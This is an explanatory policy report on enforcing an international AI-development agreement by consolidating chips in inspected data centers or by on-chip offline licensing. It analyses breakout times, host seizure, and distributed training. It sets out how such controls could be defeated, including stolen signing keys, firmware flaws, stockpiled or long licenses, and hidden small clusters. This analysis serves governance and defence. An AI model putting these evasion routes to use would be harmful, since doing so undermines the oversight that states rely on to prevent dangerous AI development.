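# Physical seizure of consolidated AI compute versus compromise of on-chip control keys

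## Two ways to keep AI chips under an agreement

An international agreement to limit AI development would have to control the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed two main ways to do this. Under consolidation, governments would move the chips into a limited number of declared data centers, or keep them there, and open those sites to inspectors. Under on-chip control, owners could keep their chips wherever they want, but a mechanism in each chip's circuits or firmware (the low-level software that starts the chip) would stop it from working without a signed permission, or license. No government has built either system, so most claims about them rest on design documents. Consolidation can fail if a state seizes a data center full of chips, and on-chip control can fail if someone steals the key, the secret number used to produce licenses.

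### Why chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings through an enormous number of small arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. The model's capability depends on how many of these steps the developer can run and how good the training methods are. Methods and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, but the chips that perform the steps are physical objects that can be counted.

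Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build a full draft treaty on this difference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and want to halt development of AI far smarter than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. Chips suit this purpose because a leading AI project needs thousands of them, they are expensive, their supply chain is concentrated, and the largest clusters can be detected by their buildings and power draw. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

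A count of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what worries people. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The proxy also becomes less reliable over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, after three years of unrestricted research, a developer could do with one chip what once took 27. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods, though Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach needing far less computation would get around it.

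### Consolidation: Article V of the draft agreement

The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data center chip. Article V of the draft covers any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold leaves out nearly all private individuals. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work on a task together over a network. An owner therefore cannot escape the rule just by spreading chips over several buildings.

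The 16-chip limit comes from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on realistic but optimistic assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, where the supervised range begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where training is forbidden. A lower chip limit would leave less room for cheating but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes their own limit.

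Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every such cluster on its territory, place it in a declared data center, and submit a register of the chips with their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips later would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body, except in emergencies. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction. Rules like these target diversion, the secret use or removal of monitored chips, which is easier when an owner can write a chip off as broken.

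Inspectors must also be able to get to the sites. In the draft's example, a verification team can reach any cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. This would limit how remote a site can be, but it does not oblige the host (the state where the site is located) to admit inspectors within 12 hours. If a state has more sites than inspectors can cover, the technical body can require it to merge some.

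Under this form of consolidation, a large data center can stay where it is, in private hands, as long as its owner accepts monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Governments may still need to compel owners by law. For the United States, the draft points to eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation.

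Consolidation lets the coalition's inspectors confirm that the chips are present and monitor what they do. Scher and colleagues write, "Consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary," and they expect the prospect of having chips disabled to deter cheating. A host that wants the chips for itself also benefits from consolidation, because they are already in one place.

### Dispersed chips: offline licensing

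If chips stay scattered, the control has to be built into each one. Offline licensing works somewhat like a prepaid electricity meter, which cuts off the supply when the credit runs out and restores it when the owner enters a new code. Two groups of researchers outlined the idea, and Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) later turned it into a specific design that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update.

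The scheme only works if the chip can tell a genuine license from a forgery without contacting the regulator. Public-key signatures make this possible. A digital signature is a number calculated from the exact content of a message and a secret number called the signing key. The owner of the signing key also publishes a related number, the public key. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature matches a particular message, but they can't use it to sign a new message.

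A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows how such a lopsided arrangement can exist. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the signing key is 7. To sign the message "4", the regulator multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The chip receives the message and the signature, multiplies three 16s together, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the chip accepts it. If someone had changed the message to 5 on the way, the calculation would still give 4 and the check would fail.

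A forger could break this toy example in a minute by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and using those factors to work out the 7. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which, as far as anyone has publicly shown, ordinary computers cannot factor in any useful time. Real systems also reduce a long message to a number of fixed length before signing it. The signature shows who approved the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message.

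A license in Petrie's design is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number of its own, and grants an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 ticks a little under two billion times a second, so that is about six days of work. The cycle runs as follows:

1. At startup the chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then looks in its memory for an unused license. If it finds none, it sends a request for one and does no computing.
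2. The chip tests the license. The chip number must match its own, the license's serial number must be higher than that of any license it has used before, the allowance must make sense (a negative number does not), and the signature must fit the regulator's public key, which the firmware contains.
3. If the license passes, the chip stores its serial number in protected memory, so that nobody can load the same license twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
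4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

No step needs the data center to be connected to a network. The owner of a sealed-off data center can read out the chips' numbers, send them to the regulator by email or through a website, and load the files that come back. To stop the chips, the regulator stops issuing licenses and waits for the meters to run out, rather than switching the chips off directly. This takes longer if the allowances already in circulation are large or the owner has saved up licenses. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for evidence that the old ones are used up. The evidence would be an attestation, a report about the chip's state that the chip signs with its own secret key.

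Besides the chips' own keys, the design relies on a regulator's key that signs licenses and a manufacturer's key that signs firmware. The firmware contains both the license check and the regulator's public key, so whoever controls the manufacturer's key can rewrite or remove the check. Petrie would leave licensing decisions to someone other than the chip makers, because a company has commercial reasons not to refuse its customers. But in this design the manufacturer still has at least as much power as the regulator.

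Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a first version in about three months and a more robust one in six, and that existing chips might support licensing within a year. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 already has most of what the design requires: signature checks on firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and memory that is hard to alter. Nvidia has not published how much of that memory is free for recording used licenses. The design would still be vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip, but Petrie hopes these would need costly equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

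Scher and colleagues raise a simpler objection, that owners could decline to install the update. Petrie responds that governments could require it by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty, and then ask for attestations as evidence. That may work on companies that want more chips or fear the courts, but it does little about a hidden stockpile. New chips are easier because the manufacturer can load the firmware before selling them, but a licensing scheme that covers chips already sold would first require finding them, just as consolidation does.

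### Custody and authorization

Control over a chip consists of custody and authorization. Custody is physical possession, which lets the holder guard, move, open, unplug or smash the chip. Authorization is the power to decide whether the chip runs. Anyone who has an ordinary chip, a suitable server and electricity can use it, so custody includes authorization. With licensing, the holder also needs a valid license to run the chip, so one party can have custody while another controls authorization.

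In a declared data center with ordinary chips, inspectors have neither custody of the chips nor keys to control them. They can count the chips, check what the machines are doing and raise the alarm. The company that runs the data center has custody, and ultimately so does the host country, whose police and army control the road to the site. If the host expels the inspectors, it can use the chips immediately.

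Under licensing, thousands of owners have custody of the chips, and whoever holds the signing keys controls authorization. A gang that steals a truckload of licensed chips can run them only until the current allowance ends, unless it can defeat the mechanism. Someone who steals the regulator's key gets no chips, but any chip owner who can obtain forged licenses from the thief can then run their chips freely. An attacker who seizes a declared data center gains authorization along with custody, whereas the owner of a dispersed chip already has custody and needs only authorization.

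Legal ownership of chips is separate from both physical possession and control over whether they run. A company can own chips that are located in another country and run only with a license from a foreign regulator, and its legal title will give it little protection if either government turns against it.

A coalition could also combine the arrangements by putting licensed chips in declared data centers. Scher and colleagues lean toward this in the long run. Their coalition would start with ongoing physical access for inspectors while it developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, since finer control would permit more uses with fewer visits. A host that seized such a site could not use the chips for long at first, but it would have them in its own workshops and have time to look for a way around the licensing.

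### Breakout, and how to compare failures

In arms control, breakout means a rush to acquire a forbidden capability. For AI, it means trying to complete prohibited development before others can stop it, and breakout time runs from the first act of escape to the completion of the prohibited work. Scher and colleagues concede that any plan that leaves AI chips in existence keeps this time short. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan keeps the chips anyway so that people can keep using existing AI systems.

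Loss of control over chips starts a breakout but does not complete it, because the attacker still has to do the training. Three measures help compare kinds of failure. The first is speed, meaning how soon the attacker has usable computing power outside anyone's supervision, and how soon after that the training is done. The second is visibility, meaning whether and when others notice. Together, speed and visibility determine how much time other states have left once they know, which is what matters to them. A six-month breakout leaves time for threats, sanctions or force if everyone sees it on the first day, but very little if it goes unnoticed for five months.

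Reversibility is whether others can restore control, and what they still cannot get back once they have. They may be able to retake a building or replace a compromised key, but they cannot recall a trained model once someone has copied it to places they do not know about.

### What exists in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that consolidation was the only feasible option at the time, short of physically destroying the world's stock of AI chips, because existing chips had limited security. They relied on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that good on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes an adversary with the skills of a competent state that would face serious consequences if caught. Weaker versions might take months.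 Deploying the mechanisms in new chips would then take about four years, according to the 2024 report. Scher and colleagues guess, more optimistically, that refitting old chips would take one to two years, provided that someone is already tracking them. By "feasible" they mean technically feasible, and they say that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

The on-chip measures that have advanced furthest in the United States have the narrower purpose of establishing where a chip is. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US export control office. The company introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data center chips, roughly the number in one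 of the very largest data centers.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from data reported by the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Because no signal travels faster than light, if a reply arrives within a millisecond of the request, the machine that sent it is at most about 150 kilometers away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer. This kind of check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it gives the checker neither custody of the chip nor the power to authorize its use, so the missing chip still works.

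Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would mandate such checks. The industry opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told one of the bill's backers, Representative Bill Foster, that the tracking it calls for was technically doable, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. On November 18, negotiators were still discussing the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip-export bills to that package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the measures needed and that the text was expected within days. The main bill of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales by keeping Nvidia's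 Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. Whether the package includes the location mandate, and in what form, depends on the text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the central passages. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The quoted requirement does not oblige a diverted chip to stop working, and it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. Commerce would choose among several kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits, so it could satisfy the requirement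 without changing the chips. Rehman objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

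## How long a breakout takes

A state that breaks out of an AI agreement has to finish its training before other states stop it. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long that takes:

breakout time = preparation + required operations ÷ (chips × usable operations per second per chip)

Preparation covers everything between the first act of escape and the start of training. The attacker may have to take over a building or unlock the chips, move them, wire them together, and load the data and code. Some of this work can happen in advance, so a government that had quietly collected its data and tested its code on a small, legal cluster could start training soon after it took over a working data center.

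### The numbers

At peak, an H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that the draft agreement uses to measure compute, and about twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. No real training run sustains peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁰ operations per second and would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Scher and colleagues set that limit cautiously, below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A state that broke out to gain an advantage would presumably want a model at least as good as the best existing ones, which takes far more computation.

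Developers publish few figures on the size of their training runs. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest models at the end of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, had taken about a thousand times as much computation as the largest runs over the internet. That is around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also found that frontier training runs were growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

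The training times in the table exclude preparation. The last row corresponds roughly to the largest data centers at the end of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ (draft limit) | 5 × 10²⁶ (largest runs, 2025) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ (extrapolated to late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days | 9.5 months |
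| 300,000 | 56 minutes | 19 days | 3 months |

These times could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI assumes that a large site reaches 30 percent of peak speed, which would stretch the 58 days to 97. Chips also break down. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues recount in *Agora* (2026) that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. At the same failure rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Soldiers who seized the site would need skilled engineers to keep such a run going.

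The number of operations required is the least certain quantity. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut it threefold each year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold. After one year, the 58-day run would take 19 days at the threefold rate and about one day at the 60-fold rate.

### Detection and response

Other states can stop a breakout only if detection time plus response time is shorter than breakout time. Detection time runs from the first act of escape until the other states know about it, and response time runs from then until they have stopped the training. Suppose a host openly expels the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips and starts a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The other states know at once and have about 58 days to respond. If the host instead misuses the site quietly and they notice after 40 days, they have 18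 days left.

A run could exceed the 10²⁴ limit before inspectors arrive. In the 12 hours they might need to reach a site under the draft, 100,000 chips could do more than four times the permitted computation. Only people or instruments already at the site could detect a run that short. This is one reason to give inspectors continuous access at large sites, as Scher and colleagues propose for the early years.

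Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn each material into part of a bomb. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium could be ready within weeks, so the agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium that a state would first have to extract from spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment or time in a reactor.

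An AI agreement could set its inspection intervals the same way, with shorter ones for larger sites. If states needed 30 days to organize a response, inspectors would have to detect a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations within 28 days of its start at a site with 100,000 chips, but would have about 18 months at a site with 10,000. These intervals would have to shrink over the years because, unlike the chemistry of plutonium, AI training methods keep improving, which shortens a breakout.

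*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposes borrowing another idea from the IAEA, that chips and their casings don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. That evidence still has to reach someone in time, so a seal that inspectors check once a year offers little protection against a two-month breakout.

### Training on dispersed chips

The table assumes that all the chips work together efficiently, as they do in a single data center. If someone steals a signing key or finds a flaw in the firmware, the chips released from control may belong to many owners in many places. How useful they are for training depends on the connections between them.

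During training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's settings should change. The groups then have to combine their changes, or their copies of the model diverge. Data centers do this over links that carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second, more than a thousand times faster than a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with ordinary methods would take 5,000 years.

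Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. The groups can train separately for longer before combining their changes, and they can round the changes and send only the largest ones. Either method can make the model learn a little less from each operation.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest run of this kind up to then, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Anyone could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Their connections ran at 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed by a factor of more than 146. The chips were therefore computing 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent in INTELLECT-1, an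 earlier run with a much smaller model. These percentages account for time lost to communication, but not for any loss in how well the model learns.

The finished model did about as well on several standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues note that the two models' training data differed, so the comparison is loose. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it in 2026 is far behind frontier models.

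Avraham and colleagues used much less powerful equipment to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Most of their 330 machines had consumer graphics cards and were connected over the internet. Each machine that did the training held only one part of the model. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as H100s in a data center would have.

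By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. That gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B and 2.6 × 10²² for the smaller model. A data center with 100,000 H100s could train Covenant-72B in 80 minutes and the smaller model in under five.

Efficiency also falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight cut effective computation by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a sixfold reduction at 10,000 sites. With 100,000 chips spread over 10,000 sites, the 58-day run would take almost a year. That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, and newer methods may do better. In *SPICE* (2026), exchanging less data with more partners gave better results than exchanging more data with fewer, and it limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute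 Governance?* (2026), Rahman modeled training across many small sites and concluded that it could exceed every existing or proposed limit despite the losses.

Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at the scale of the largest training runs, but doubts that internet projects will gather enough chips to reach that scale this decade. A stolen key would only partly solve that problem, because thousands of owners would still have to agree to train the same model, and any of them could report the project.

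However, the chips may not be that scattered. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects on the internet from large cloud companies that train one model across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run of the second kind, across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centers. On-chip licensing would let it stay there. A company that got around the licenses at its own large site would not need to gather chips or link sites, and its training would take as long as the table shows for a site of that size.

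### Gathering chips in one place

Owners of scattered chips could avoid the losses by moving the chips into one building, but a large site is easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that sites whose owners make no effort to hide them are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large water chillers look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

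The figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis, in which a program sorted satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

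Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Sales records help set an upper bound on the number of hidden chips, although knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

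The sites that are hardest to find would also be slow at very large training runs. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need 16 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one with 10,000 would need 19 months, and one near the upper end of the range would need only a few months. As training methods improve, smaller sites will become fast enough to matter.

### Fine-tuning and running existing models

A breakout could use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for some purpose, instead of training one from scratch. Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chatbot with 14.8 billion tokens of extra training, little more than 1 percent of what the original training had used. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit,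 and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in 72 days, and 100,000 could reach it in 17 minutes.

Running a model, called inference, takes even fewer chips. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of 16, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, could hold such a model.

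Dispersal is also less of an obstacle here. Separate copies of a model can work on separate tasks with little traffic between them, so chips freed in a thousand places could all be useful immediately. The same applies to part of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well, because making the attempts is inference. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that Epoch AI describes, more than 800 machines contributed to such a run over the internet, and the machines making the attempts supplied four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

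Barnett is most concerned about models that can do AI research. Such a model could find better training methods just by running, and those methods would shorten any later breakout. The formula would then overestimate the time a breakout takes, because the number of operations required would fall during the breakout.

### Copies of a finished model

Training produces a file of the model's settings, known as its weights. A one-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and a 500-megabit-per-second connection can send it in about four and a half hours. Recovering the chips would therefore not undo a completed breakout.

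Deleting the file would not be enough because, as Barnett explains, ordinary training already places copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even a state that had deleted everything would have no accepted way to prove it. If the model were dangerous, governments would also have to control inference, which means finding and monitoring clusters far smaller than those used for training. Barnett rates a failure of chip monitoring as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

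A response can also come too late even if the run never finishes, because the attacker can save intermediate versions of the model. A state that stops the 58-day run on day 50 prevents only the last 14 percent of the training. If the attacker saved a copy that morning, it probably has a model almost as good as the one it wanted, and it can resume training from that copy if it finds more chips.

### Whether breaking out pays

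How quickly others detect a breakout also affects whether a state would attempt one. Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyze this with a simple model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their report is about a proposed on-chip control in which a separate, tamper-resistant processor enforces agreed rules on an AI chip or proves that its owner has followed them.

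In the model, two rival powers have an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly cheat. Once one discovers that the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too and they race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each side of continued cooperation, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 2 means that winning is worth twice as much as cooperation.
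- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that cheats first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of zero. The expected value of cheating is therefore U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie take U(W) as 1.5 and P(doom) as 0.1. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so cheating is worthwhile only for a state that thinks it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent, so a modest advantage is enough to make cheating attractive.

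If a catastrophe is likely enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a state that would be sure to win the race if no catastrophe occurred. Aarne and Petrie give the condition for this as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which appears to be an error, because their own inequality gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the corrected threshold is one third, rather than the printed formula's two thirds.

Detection time enters the model through P(W|D), the cheater's chance of winning. This stays near 50 percent if the rival notices at once, but a long head start raises it. Aarne and Petrie think monitoring could be fast enough to keep it below 74 percent. They give no formula for turning days of head start into a probability, so inspectors cannot use the model to decide how often to visit. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that real states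 would probably prefer defeat, and that preference makes cheating more tempting when P(doom) is low.

They also compare agreements that only detect violations with agreements enforced by the chips themselves. With detection alone, both sides keep many unrestricted chips, so the victim of cheating can respond quickly. This holds P(W|D) near 50 percent, but the race that follows could be very fast and dangerous. Where the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around the controls races against a rival whose chips are still locked. Its lead would grow slowly if it had to tamper with chips one by one, but a flaw in the software or firmware could free large numbers of them at once.

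## Open seizure of a data center by its host

Seizure is the open takeover of a data center and its chips, by force or by law. The host government is the party most likely to do it, because its police can reach the site and its courts can give the operator orders. A seizure always ends the inspectors' supervision, but it takes property from someone only if the chips' owner is unwilling. If the owner is a company that is happy to cooperate with the host government, the government only has to remove the inspectors.

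Governments also interfere with data centers without seizing them. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that host governments, including close US allies, may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations. Using these powers is regulation, and it becomes seizure only if the host uses them to shut out the inspectors or put the chips to prohibited work. Withdrawing from a treaty is a separate legal step, since a state can withdraw and still let inspectors stay, or expel them while insisting that it remains a member. Diversion is secret, unlike open seizure, so a host that diverts chips needs the inspectors to stay and believe that nothing is wrong.

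### From expulsion to restart

No declared AI data centers exist yet, so any account of a seizure is an inference from the draft agreement and from what states have done with other equipment.

The host would probably begin by announcing that some emergency, or another state's bad faith, had released it from its obligations. It would then tell the inspectors to leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, so both governments would hear of an expulsion within hours. Next, technicians would disconnect the cameras and network monitors. The loss of signal would also raise an alarm, but afterwards outsiders would have to rely on satellites, power readings and spies.

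The host also needs people to run the site. It can order the operating company to continue under new instructions, or replace the managers and keep the local technicians, who are subject to its laws. Foreign engineers may leave if the host lets them. The operators would then stop the permitted work, reinstall software where necessary, and load the host's code and data. Expelling the inspectors could take a day, but restarting the site could take days or weeks, depending on how much the host had prepared and how much the existing staff helped.

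### What the host has and what it lacks

A host that seizes a data center gets a working installation, with chips already racked, connected by fast links, and supplied with power and cooling. Building one from nothing is slow, and in some parts of the United States, according to Brookings, it takes years just to secure power and a grid connection. Seizure therefore removes most of the preparation from the breakout time. The host could also move chips to an unmonitored site, though this would add some weeks. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while a wafer-sized processor such as the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

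A host that seizes a data center may not gain administrator access, because the operator may keep the credentials in another country and revoke them when the seizure starts. That would delay the host, but whoever physically holds ordinary servers can usually wipe them and install new software. Wiping destroys the stored data but leaves the chips usable.

Encrypted model weights are better protected, because if the decryption keys are abroad, the host may have the files but be unable to read them. This matters a great deal to a host that wants to steal a particular company's model, but less to one that plans to train its own or start from a capable model that anyone can download.

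Skilled staff are harder to replace. Large training runs break down often, and people who have never managed one would lose time at each interruption. The host would also lose deliveries of spare parts and the chip maker's technical support. But installed software would still work without its maker's help, and the site could keep training on fewer chips as parts failed.

### Chips that need a license

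All of this assumes ordinary chips, which work just as well after the inspectors leave. Licensed chips would stop working when their allowances ran out.

If a host seized 100,000 H100s, each with a fresh license like the sample in Petrie's design, which lasts about six days, the site could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations before the licenses expired. This is fifty times the draft agreement's limit for a training run, but a tenth of what the largest runs of 2025 used. With 90-day licenses, the host could complete one of those larger runs in 58 days, about a month before the licenses expired.

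The protection therefore depends on keeping licenses much shorter than the training run they are meant to prevent, and on stopping owners from stockpiling them. A host planning a seizure would have strong reason to request long licenses, citing convenience. That argument would have some merit, because a dispute or breakdown at the licensing office would also stop lawful users within six days.

### Does consolidation shorten the path to a breakout?

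The objection to consolidation runs as follows:

1. To train a frontier model quickly, a state needs many chips in one place, or in a few places with good connections.
2. A state that gathers chips in breach of an agreement needs time to do it and risks discovery.
3. Consolidation gathers the chips in advance, legally, and provides the power and cooling.
4. The host has custody of the site, and ordinary chips work for whoever has custody.
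5. A host that decides to break out can therefore start training within days or weeks, and at a large site it may finish before other states can stop it.

The third premise is only partly true. Companies have already built very large data centers for commercial reasons, and Article V of the draft lets these stay where they are. A government could seize 100,000 chips on its own territory today, with no agreement in force. Consolidation adds only the smaller clusters, and any sites that the coalition's technical body tells a state to merge, to what a government could seize in this way.

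Merging sites within one country may not change much either. A government that seized eight linked sites with 12,500 chips each would need about 87 days for a run that takes 58 days in one building, assuming the loss that Epoch AI cites for splitting a run over eight sites. If the sites were in eight different countries, a single host would get only 12,500 chips and need about 15 months. The number of chips under one government therefore matters more than the number in one building, and the draft's rules on merging sites within a state don't address how many chips one government holds.

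Scher and colleagues reply that concentrated chips are easier to watch and to disable. Watching works well against secret cheating but helps less against open seizure, which everyone already knows about, and they acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For overt violations, the draft relies first on diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then on whatever other means states have to disrupt the project. The reply therefore depends mainly on disabling the chips. This is deterrence by denial, since a host that expects to lose the chips before it can finish has little reason to start. Scher and colleagues think states could probably shut down a data center without much collateral damage, so they do not require sites to be away from cities. Shutting down a site against its host's will could mean attacking it, which has its own dangers.

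Scher and colleagues concede that letting the chips exist may leave others too little time to respond, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough. The response to an open seizure depends almost entirely on that will, because others already know of the violation once the host sends the inspectors home.

The draft's decision rules make enforcement harder in the most important cases. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can take new action only by consensus. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. If either country seized the sites on its own soil, the council could not act against it, and the other country would have to respond outside the council, alone or with allies.

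### Who hosts the chips and who runs them

The United States would have the most to seize. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that the country has about 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues studied the rest of the world, using public reports on 775 data center projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They recorded where each project's operator had its headquarters, and used investment as a rough substitute for computing power because few projects publish their chip counts.

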